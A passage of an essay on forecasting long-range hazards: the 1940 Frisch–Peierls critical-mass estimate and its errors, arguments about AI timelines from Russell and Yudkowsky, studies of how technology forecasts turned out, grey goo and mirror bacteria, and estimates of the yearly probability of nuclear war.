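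They still had to work out the critical mass. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. How big the lump has to be depends mainly on the fission cross-section, which is the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Physicists measure it in barns, and one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Nobody had measured it for fast neutrons in separated uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls assumed 10 barns. The calculation then takes four steps:

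- At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, there are n = 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimetre.
- A neutron travels on average 1/(n × cross-section) before it hits a nucleus, which is 2.6 centimetres.
- With 2.3 new neutrons per fission, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
- A sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

They suggested a bomb of about one kilogram, and calculated that five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

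The cross-section they used was much too large. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, by the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), gives the modern value as about 1.2 barns and the real critical mass as 46 kilograms. In their formula, the critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so correcting this alone would have raised their answer almost 600-fold, to about 350 kilograms. They also ignored neutrons bouncing off nuclei without splitting them, which keeps neutrons inside the metal longer, and assumed too low a density. These mistakes partly offset the error in the cross-section.

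Merle Tuve, in Washington, had already published measurements in 1939 that implied a better number, about 0.4 barns, but Frisch and Peierls seem to have overlooked them. With 0.4 barns, their formula would have given a critical mass of about nine tonnes, and the bomb would have looked hopeless. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that their guess of 10 barns was not unreasonable at the time, but *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls their assumptions physically wrong. James Chadwick soon noticed the conflict with Tuve's result. He suspected that Tuve's number was too low, because the nucleus itself has an area of about 1.7 barns, and he started new measurements in Liverpool with Frisch.

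The estimates then moved up and down as people measured and recalculated.

| Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 10 | 0.6 kg |
| British MAUD committee, 1941, most likely | 2 | 9 kg |
| British MAUD committee, 1941, pessimistic | 1.5 | 43 kg |
| Oppenheimer, Los Alamos, April 1943 | 1.5 | 60 kg |
| Modern value | 1.2 | 46 kg |

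The mass largely determined how long the job would take. Frisch and Peierls thought that a plant with 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, one kilogram takes ten days and 46 kilograms take 15 months. Two tonnes take 55 years. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium project, had two tonnes in mind on 6 August 1945. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) recounts that he at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima, because he could not imagine the Americans obtaining that much. At other times he had mentioned figures as low as ten kilograms, so he had apparently never worked the number out carefully. (Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break today's codes have also fallen a long way.)

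### From memorandum to bomb

The British government responded to the memorandum by setting up the MAUD committee, chaired by G. P. Thomson, one of the physicists Szilard had failed to interest in his idea a few years before. In 1941 the committee concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. That October James Chadwick told two American visitors that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99% chance of producing an explosive reaction. Less than three years earlier, Fermi had put the chance at 10%, though for a broader claim, since Chadwick's assumed that the hardest part, separating the uranium-235, had been done.

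The reactor followed on 2 December 1942, according to Herbert Anderson, who helped build it under Fermi. It also opened a second route to a bomb, because it turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which is far easier to separate from uranium than uranium-235 is. Nobody had made plutonium before December 1940, so a forecaster in 1939 who listed every obstacle to separating uranium-235 would have missed the route that led to the Nagasaki bomb.

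The physicists who expected the next generation to build the bomb were also predicting what governments would do. In peacetime, perhaps no government would have paid for the separation plants, and the physicists might have been right.

### The argument from Rutherford to AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell used this history in an online debate about AI, where some other participants thought that machines smarter than people were a very long way off. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, replied that someone may see how to do something within hours of an authority calling it impossible. He added that this does not prove AI will end the world.

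The figure of "hours" depends on Szilard's memory of when he read the newspaper. It also covers only the time between the dismissal and his idea, which still lacked a suitable element. The first reactor came nine years later and the bomb twelve. So the case supports Russell's point that an expert's "never" can be overturned quickly, but gives much less support to the view that the technology itself can arrive overnight.

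Yudkowsky makes a broader argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay begins with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. A student who is alone usually responds, but people in a group often sit still because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argues that no such signal will come before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), because important technologies often still seem decades away to scientists five years before they arrive. Fermi's 10% is one of his examples. He concludes that people who wait for experts to agree that the danger is close will act too late. MIRI, the AI safety institute where he works, quotes his description of waiting in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017): "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the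 best case".

The obvious objection is that Yudkowsky chose the examples because of how they turned out. Any technology that came as a surprise will have had doubters, and people remember the famous ones. There are also plenty of examples of experts expecting a technology too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, within two decades, but no one has yet built a commercial fusion power station. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained in 2017 that AI had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. AI has since advanced so far that the complaint looks dated, but it fairly described the field's earlier record.

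Suppose someone had predicted every January from 1903 to 1942 that nobody would achieve a chain reaction within the next five years. The first 35 predictions would have been right and the last five wrong. That record is excellent by most standards, but it would have been useless as a warning. Yudkowsky and his critics can therefore both be right. Experts who say "not soon" may usually be correct, but they may sound just as confident when the technology is less than five years away.

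The chain reaction case is a reason not to wait until experts feel that a technology is close, but it is not evidence that one is close. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that not knowing when AI is coming is different from knowing that it is far away. That is correct, but not knowing is also different from knowing that AI is near. Russell makes an argument that does not depend on past surprises. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he points out that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. His argument compares the time remaining with the lead time needed to prepare, so it holds even if the experts are right about how far away the technology is.

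### How past technology forecasts turned out

A fairer test is to collect many forecasts before looking at how they turned out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) says there is little work on how well long-range forecasting succeeds, though it counts Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, as a success lasting nearly 50 years.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, summarise earlier reviews and add one of their own. In a 2013 review, Fye and colleagues checked forecasts that gave a date. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so an event predicted for 20 years ahead had to happen after 14 to 26 years. In 2002, Albright examined a group's 1967 forecasts about the year 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) revisited 18 predictions made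 in 1981 about mental health care. Kott and Perconti asked senior US Army scientists whether each of 81 predictions about military technology in 2020, most of them from the 1990s, had come true.

| Review | Forecasts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | 14% |
| Albright | Computers and communications, 33 years ahead | About 80% |
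| Albright | Other fields, 33 years ahead | Below about 50% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Mental health care, 30 years ahead | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology, about 20–30 years ahead | 76% |

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if a working system had passed its tests anywhere in the world by 2020, so a technology that arrived ten years early counted as a success. Fye and colleagues would usually have counted it as a failure. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit, and published in 2018, two years before the date in the predictions. The mental health result is 13 out of 18, which someone tossing a coin would equal or beat about one time in 20.

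Wells would have passed the stricter test. He wrote his novel in 1913 and set his atomic war in 1956, 43 years later, so any date from 1943 to 1969 would count. But people remember him because of how things turned out.

People forecast some kinds of technology better than others. In Kott and Perconti's sample, predictions about sensing, computing and communications scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright, who found a similar pattern in his own review, suggested that forecasters could extend an existing trend in computing, since computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967. Szilard had no such trend to extend, because nobody had knowingly split a uranium atom before December 1938.

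These reviews mostly test predictions that something will arrive, so they provide little evidence of how often experts wrongly call a technology remote, as Rutherford did. Measuring this would require collecting dismissals too, including the forgotten ones that were correct. Kott and Perconti consider a missed technology as serious as a false prediction, but they left counting the misses to later research.

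## Self-copying nanomachines and mirror bacteria: hazards nobody has built

In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described how machines the size of bacteria could copy themselves and consume the living world. Forty years later nobody has built such a machine. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary bacteria and do not exist either. Both could multiply after a tiny release, but the evidence that anyone could build them was very different in the two cases.

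### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny robots that would make products by joining molecules in a planned order. One assembler would be too slow to be much use on its own, so he proposed having assemblers build more assemblers first. The chemist Richard Smalley later calculated that a single robot placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of anything. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler assumed that a complete self-copying system would contain a billion atoms and place a million atoms a second. Each copy would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and after ten hours one machine would have become 69 billion.

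Drexler saw that the same ability could be disastrous. Tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this "grey goo". According to the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a machine capable of this would have to not only copy itself but also carry all its own instructions, move around, and contain the equipment to turn living matter into parts.

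The idea reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. Joy argued that a bomb explodes only once, while the products of nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics might multiply. Nuclear weapons had also needed rare materials and large facilities, but he feared that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Unlike most people who warn about distant hazards, he also gave a date. Because of recent progress in electronics built from single molecules, he thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020.

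Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers would never work. He argued that many neighbouring atoms move at once in a chemical reaction, so a robot would need to control all of them. Its fingers would themselves be made of atoms, which would make them too big for enough of them to fit (he called this the "fat fingers" problem). Atoms would also bond to the fingers and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

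In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react through ordinary chemistry, much as ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, do. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make things like steel or silicon chips. He said that pushing two molecules together outside water gives too little control over how they react.

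The ribosome was Drexler's best evidence. It shows that molecular machines can follow instructions and build complicated things, but the dispute was over whether they can do so with hard, dry materials. Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle this. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) says that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. He also welcomes a review by a committee of the US National Research Council, which found that the performance of such systems could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The committee didn't call the systems impossible, but it left open whether anyone could build them.

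### Nanoparticles first

By 2004 the British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the risks of nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-copying nanorobots were possible. Its safety discussion focused mostly on manufactured nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen. The academies advised factories and laboratories to treat these particles as hazardous, and they advised everyone to avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known.

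Drexler had also moved on. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. Small robot arms fixed inside a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient, and an arm removed from the factory would do nothing. The factory would also need a supply of purified materials. A runaway replicator would therefore take difficult, deliberate engineering that no manufacturer would have a reason to do. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He and Phoenix were more worried that cheap factories would turn out ordinary, non-copying weapons in huge quantities and start an arms race. (Critics of long-range AI warnings also complain of distraction.)

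This was mainly an argument about motives. Drexler still said that physics allowed runaway replication. He and Phoenix had good reasons to think that nobody would build a replicator by accident or for profit, but those reasons do not apply to someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. The protection against such a person is the difficulty of the engineering.

The engineering is still very difficult, and nobody has built the desktop factory, let alone the replicator. Chemists have made molecular motors and switches, and in 2013 a group in Manchester made a molecular machine that moved along a track and joined amino acids in the order it met them. In 2021 American researchers reported that clusters of frog cells could sweep loose cells together into new clusters, which then did the same. The process lasted a few generations, in a dish where the researchers supplied the loose cells.

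Meanwhile, evidence emerged of a hazard from nanoparticles. A carbon nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon, thousands of times thinner than a hair. Some are long, stiff and durable, like asbestos fibres, a resemblance the British academies had already noted. To test whether nanotubes cause similar harm, Poland and colleagues in 2008 injected 50 micrograms of fibres into the abdomens of mice, where mesothelioma can start. Different groups received long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long asbestos or short asbestos. Within a week, the long nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring similar to that caused by long asbestos, while the short and tangled ones had little effect.

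That experiment was too short to test for cancer. Takagi and colleagues, also in 2008, gave a much larger dose, 3 milligrams, to mice with a genetic defect that makes tumours more likely, and most developed mesothelioma within about six months. By body weight, that dose is equivalent to injecting roughly eight grams into an adult human. The same group later tried far smaller amounts.

| Nanotubes injected per mouse | Mice with mesothelioma |
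|---|---|
| 300 micrograms | 19 of 20 |
| 30 micrograms | 17 of 20 |
| 3 micrograms | 5 of 20 |

Injection bypasses the nose and lungs, so these studies identify a hazard without showing how much risk workers face. In a 2016 study by Kasai and colleagues, rats breathed nanotubes for six hours a day, five days a week, for two years. Lung cancer increased in males at 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre of air and in both sexes at 2 milligrams, but none of the rats developed mesothelioma. The lower concentration is 200 times the limit that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended in 2013. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the type of nanotube used in the Takagi and Kasai experiments as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and found too little evidence to classify the others. Factories did not produce nanotubes on a large scale until this century,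 so if nanotubes cause cancer as slowly as asbestos does, few cases would have appeared yet.

### Why mirror bacteria might escape their enemies

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules, and would work just as well as the original if it had suitable food. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse thousands of molecules at once.

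Biologists at first thought this isolation would make mirror life safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined a separate biology that would not interact with ours. Church was later among the scientists who argued nearly the opposite. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) say that most of them began as sceptics and that some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. They came to see the isolation as the main danger, because other organisms keep bacteria in check by interacting with them.

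A mirror bacterium could kill its host without toxins if it kept multiplying in the blood and tissues. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Its first line of defence recognises particular molecules on their surface by shape, and would probably miss the mirror versions. The second line, which includes antibodies, can in principle recognise almost any shape, but it usually needs a signal from the first line, and it needs other cells to cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces. Mirror proteins resist cutting, and experiments show that they do not reliably provoke antibodies.

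Nobody can test this on a mirror bacterium, so the evidence comes from mirror molecules and from people with defective immune systems. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, point to two kinds of inherited disorder that each disable one part of the immune response. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40% of patients despite treatment. Mirror bacteria might evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. But some defences do not depend on handedness. Certain immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos without recognising them, then attack what they have swallowed with reactive forms of oxygen.

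There is another reason to doubt that the immune system would miss mirror bacteria. Ting Zhu, a biologist who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, notes in *Nature* (2025) that complex sugars in living things are less uniform in handedness than proteins or DNA. He argues that a whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger response than its proteins do alone. Researchers could test parts of this argument using only mirror molecules.

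Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium, because they could not use its genetic machinery. Predators would struggle to digest it, and many of the antibiotics that microbes use against each other would not work on it. But it would have less food available, because most sugars in nature have the wrong handedness for it. It would depend heavily on nutrients that have no handedness. Some common bacteria can live on these, but they grow more slowly.

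### Starting dose and the balance of births and deaths

For a hazard that copies itself, the starting dose matters surprisingly little. If a population doubles in a time T, the time it takes to grow from N₀ to N is

time = T × log₂(N ÷ N₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings. A release a million times smaller needs only 20 more doublings to reach the same mass, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The table shows how long it would take to produce one tonne of Drexler's replicators, which double every 1,000 seconds, or of mirror bacteria, which are assumed for illustration to double once a day.

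| Number released | Replicators | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 hours | 60 days |
| 1,000 | 15 hours | 50 days |
| 1 million | 13 hours | 40 days |
| 1 billion | 10 hours | 30 days |

If asbestos risk is proportional to dose, inhaling a thousandth as much means a thousandth of the risk. With a hazard that copies itself, starting with a thousandth as much only delays the harm, by under three hours or by ten days depending on how fast it copies.

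No population can double forever, because food or energy runs out, and it can grow only if births exceed deaths. Imagine a pond where ordinary bacteria divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, with viruses and predators causing 80% of the deaths. A mirror bacterium in the same pond might find so little food that it divides only 0.4 times a day. But if it escaped the viruses and predators, its death rate would be 0.2 a day, and its numbers would double about every three and a half days. If viruses and predators caused only half the deaths, the mirror bacterium's death rate would be 0.5 a day, and its population would die out.

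The number released matters mostly at the start, when a few cells may die by chance before they divide. In the simplest model, the probability that one cell's line dies out is the death rate divided by the birth rate. In the first pond this is 50% for one cell and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, for ten. Keeping releases small would therefore add little safety if the surroundings favour growth. In the second pond, even a tonne of cells would eventually disappear.

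Ecologists disagree about which conditions mirror bacteria would face in the wild. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled competition between mirror and natural bacteria, and concluded that lack of food and competition from established species would severely limit mirror life across a broad range of conditions. In *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (2026), Agashe, Binder and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on models in which both kinds of bacteria die at the same rate. When Pla-Mauri and colleagues added a predator that eats only natural bacteria, the mirror bacteria could invade. They treat this as a special case, for damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues answer that viruses and predators are often the main causes of bacterial death in surface water, living soil and other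 food-rich places.

The critics, several of whom helped write the original warning, seem right about what the models imply. But the models show only that invasion could happen, and its likelihood depends on growth and death rates that nobody has measured for a mirror bacterium. Predators might also cope better than the warning suggests. The forum post *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation* points out that fats, which mostly lack handedness, account for about 27% of the calories in a common gut bacterium. A predator could live partly on these fats while it adapted to the rest. Cooper and Sweere accept that predators could evolve to digest mirror molecules, but expect little pressure on them to do so until mirror bacteria were common.

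### At least a decade away

Adamala and colleagues judged that the capability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American grants for work towards mirror cells, both from 2019, totaling nearly $4 million.

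The estimate is based on how much work remains. Chemists can already make mirror DNA thousands of units long and some large mirror proteins, but the work is slow. Zhu says his group took almost four years to make a chain of about 470 amino acids, the longest reported, and a cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components. The group has been working on a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from finishing. Someone would then have to assemble all the components into a cell that lives and divides. Nobody has done this even with ordinary molecules from living cells, which are far easier to get.

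Zhu says that mirror organisms lie "well beyond the reach of present-day science". Adamala and colleagues would agree, and one of them, Jonathan Jones, has said that mirror bacteria are not an imminent threat, according to his employer, The Sainsbury Laboratory. Adamala's group asked for limits now mainly because they doubt that any defence would work once mirror bacteria existed. Vaccines and drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat all the wild animals, plants and soils that the bacteria might reach. Laboratory safeguards can fail, and once one team had created a mirror bacterium with built-in safeguards, another could make one without them. The last good chance to act might therefore come before anyone is able to make mirror bacteria.

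The proposed limits are fairly narrow. Funders and governments would rule out research that aims to create mirror organisms, and would stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Research on individual mirror molecules could continue, because these molecules could make long-lasting drugs and can be produced without mirror bacteria.

Zhu would wait longer to regulate. He thinks a ban now would be premature, as it would have been to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity. His proposed checkpoint is the first time anyone builds a self-copying cell of ordinary handedness from its parts. He reasons that a mirror version would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to regulate. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues instead that waiting for warning signs offers little protection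 because few of them are reliable.

Zhu's plan works only if the time between creating the ordinary cell and creating the mirror one is longer than governments need to agree on rules and enforce them. Nobody knows how long that will be. Adamala and colleagues also describe a second route, converting a living cell step by step, which might bypass the checkpoint. Zhu replies that there is too little evidence that this would work. He has an interest in the outcome, since strict limits could stop his ribosome project, but he also has more practical experience with the obstacles than most people who write about them.

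The two sides disagree most directly about the mirror ribosome. Zhu wants one because it could speed up drug discovery, and says that his simplified version could make only small proteins. At a workshop in September 2025, one participant suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, because it could open a path to self-copying systems. Others saw large technical obstacles to getting from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism. The National Academies' record of the workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), reports no consensus. One speaker thought it premature to choose measures for reducing the risk.

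International bodies have mostly favored caution. Nearly 100 people signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, and later that year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offers few foreseeable benefits. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define red lines, though neither its call nor the earlier statements are binding.

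Both the WHO and the UN board still put mirror life at least a decade away, more than a year after the original estimate. Counting down from December 2024 would have given about nine years. The WHO's wording closely follows the *Science* article, so its figure is probably a repetition rather than an independent estimate. Cooper and Sweere wrote in October 2026 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist "within the next few decades". They warn that a single breakthrough can remove a major obstacle, while steps that look simple can prove difficult.

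### Two arguments for reachability

Drexler had to argue that an unfamiliar kind of machine could work at all, and a Nobel-winning chemist could reasonably deny it. Adamala and colleagues could start from a working design, since a mirror image of any living bacterium would also work. The remaining doubts are whether anyone can build a mirror bacterium and whether it would thrive outside the laboratory.

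They could also list the missing steps and point to laboratories working on some of them, which makes their forecast easier to check than Drexler's warning. The predicted date should move closer if chemists start producing long mirror proteins in weeks instead of years, or if someone builds an ordinary cell from parts, and further away if the ribosome project is still years from success in 2035. Joy's 20-year forecast had no such milestones and relied on progress in a neighbouring field that did not lead to assemblers.

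The motives for building the two also differ. Drexler and Phoenix argued that manufacturers had no use for a free-living replicator, but some biologists wanted to make mirror bacteria, to produce drugs cheaply or out of curiosity, and the American government funded early work. The 2024 warning has probably weakened that motive among the people most likely to succeed. It may have less effect on others, and the UN board expects more groups to become capable of trying as the cost falls.

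## Nuclear war: a small yearly probability over a long period

Nine countries already have nuclear weapons, whereas nobody has built a mirror bacterium. A nuclear war could therefore happen today, and the uncertainty is about whether and when somebody will start one. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. Most recent estimates put the probability of a large nuclear war at 1% a year or less. Nuclear war is a state risk, however, so the cumulative probability keeps rising for as long as the weapons exist.

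### An estimate built on the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy later put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%.

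Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known as one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, used this crisis in 2008 to estimate how often nuclear deterrence might fail. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the calculation in four steps:

- Between 1960 and 2010, three events could have started a major crisis over Cuba, which is 6% a year. They were the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade in the 1980s, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe.
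- One of the three did lead to a crisis. A third of 6% is 2% a year.
- Such a crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of leading somebody to use a nuclear weapon, which gives 0.2% to 1% a year.
- The first use has a 10% to 50% chance of growing into full-scale war, which gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

The first two steps provide less information than they seem to, because the number of starting events cancels out. Three events in 50 years, a third of which became crises, is the same as one crisis in 50 years. The 95% confidence interval for a rate based on that single crisis runs from one in 2,000 years to one in nine.

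The last two steps are judgements. Hellman set aside Bundy's 1% because Kennedy's advisers did not know some important facts. American destroyer crews were forcing Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. According to one crew member, a captain ordered his torpedo armed before others calmed him down. The advisers also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to repel an invasion, and many American officials wanted to invade. These facts are good reasons for an estimate higher than Bundy's, but they don't show how much higher. Hellman called his result a lower bound because it left out every other cause of war. But if Bundy's 1% was right, the bottom of the range for Cuban crises would be 0.002%.

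Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, later took a simpler approach by ruling out rates that were clearly too high or too low. A rate of 10% a year is too high, because the world would probably not have survived 66 years of deterrence. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would contain about 15 crises, and he expects at least one to end in nuclear war. He therefore estimates the risk at roughly 1% a year, with a range from a third of 1% to 3%.

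The upper limit is much firmer than the lower one. If each crisis has a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one war in 15 crises is 79%. With Bundy's 1%, that chance is only 14%, and a yearly risk below 0.1% would be quite believable.

### False alarms

A nuclear war could also start by mistake. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model cases in which the United States or Russia wrongly believes it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. Weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape have all set off false alarms.

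In the American system, operators investigate when one type of sensor, such as a satellite, signals a possible attack. If a second type, such as radar, seems to confirm the signal, officers assess the threat. If they have high confidence that it is real, they brief the president, who must decide whether to launch a response before incoming missiles could disrupt it. That leaves half an hour at best, and effectively no time if a submarine fires from close to the coast.

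Barrett and colleagues calculate the yearly risk by multiplying the rate of serious false alarms by the chance that one reaches the country's leader and the chance that the leader then launches. They do this separately for calm periods and for crises, and assume that in a crisis an unresolved signal from one type of sensor may be enough to prompt a launch. They also include the possibility that someone mistakes a terrorist's nuclear bomb for an attack by the other country. Their false-alarm data come from American systems between 1977 and 1983, and they assume that Russian systems work similarly.

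The risk depends a lot on whether leaders would ever believe an alarm in calm times. Barrett and colleagues model both cases, which they call "Danger Calm" and "Safe Calm". Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm is 50 times as likely to cause a launch during a crisis, but crises take up only 1% of the time. Calm periods would still account for about two-thirds of the risk because they last so much longer. That two-thirds disappears if leaders never believe alarms in calm periods.

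Lowering the alert level part of the time reduced the risk of mistaken war in the model. But Barrett and colleagues did not recommend it outright, because it might make a deliberate attack more likely.

### Surveys of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045 (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). Superforecasters have top records in past forecasting tournaments on short-range questions. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. Members of the American public said 10%.

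The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys. Participants also estimated what would change the risk. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance and thought it would roughly double the risk. Experts thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave it only a 5% chance.

These forecasts are hard to check. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but if the 20% estimate was right, there was still an 80% chance of that outcome. Superforecasters have a better record than most experts on short-range questions, but nobody has shown that this skill carries over to rare events decades away.

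*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting report, put the chance of full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%, with an accident or false alarm as the most likely route. Hellman (2022) was far more alarmed in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, comparing the risk before the invasion to a game of Russian roulette every 15 years, and the risk during the war to one game every year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is an increase from about 1% to 17% a year. More than three years of the war have since passed without a nuclear attack. This is only weak evidence against his estimate, because at 17% a year the chance of getting through three years was still 58%.

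| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance in a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war arising from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Hellman, later | Major nuclear war | About 1% | 63% |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 30% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 22% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |

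The two estimates are for different events, but that explains little of the gap between them. A war that kills 10 million or more people is at least as likely as a full-scale war, because every full-scale war would kill that many. Yet the superforecasters' estimate is about a twentieth of Hellman's later one.

### What 81 clean years imply

A simpler estimate uses only the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for such cases. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is

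(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

With no wartime use in 81 years, this gives 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year.

The rule starts from ignorance. Let p be the yearly probability, and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first. The chance of 81 clean years in a row is (1 − p)⁸¹, which is much larger when p is small, so the record shifts belief towards small values. After the update, the density of belief in each value of p is 82(1 − p)⁸¹, where the 82 makes the total equal 1. The chance of m more clean years is (1 − p)^m for any given p. Averaging it over that density gives

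P(no use in the next m years) = ∫ 82(1 − p)^(81+m) dp = 82 ÷ (82 + m), with the integral running from 0 to 1.

The chance that nobody uses a nuclear weapon is 82/83 for one year, which leaves the 1/83 from Laplace's rule. For a century it is 82/182, or 45%, which leaves a 55% chance that somebody does.

If the yearly probability instead stays at 1/83 for the whole century, the chance of no use is (82/83)¹⁰⁰, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one use is about 70%.

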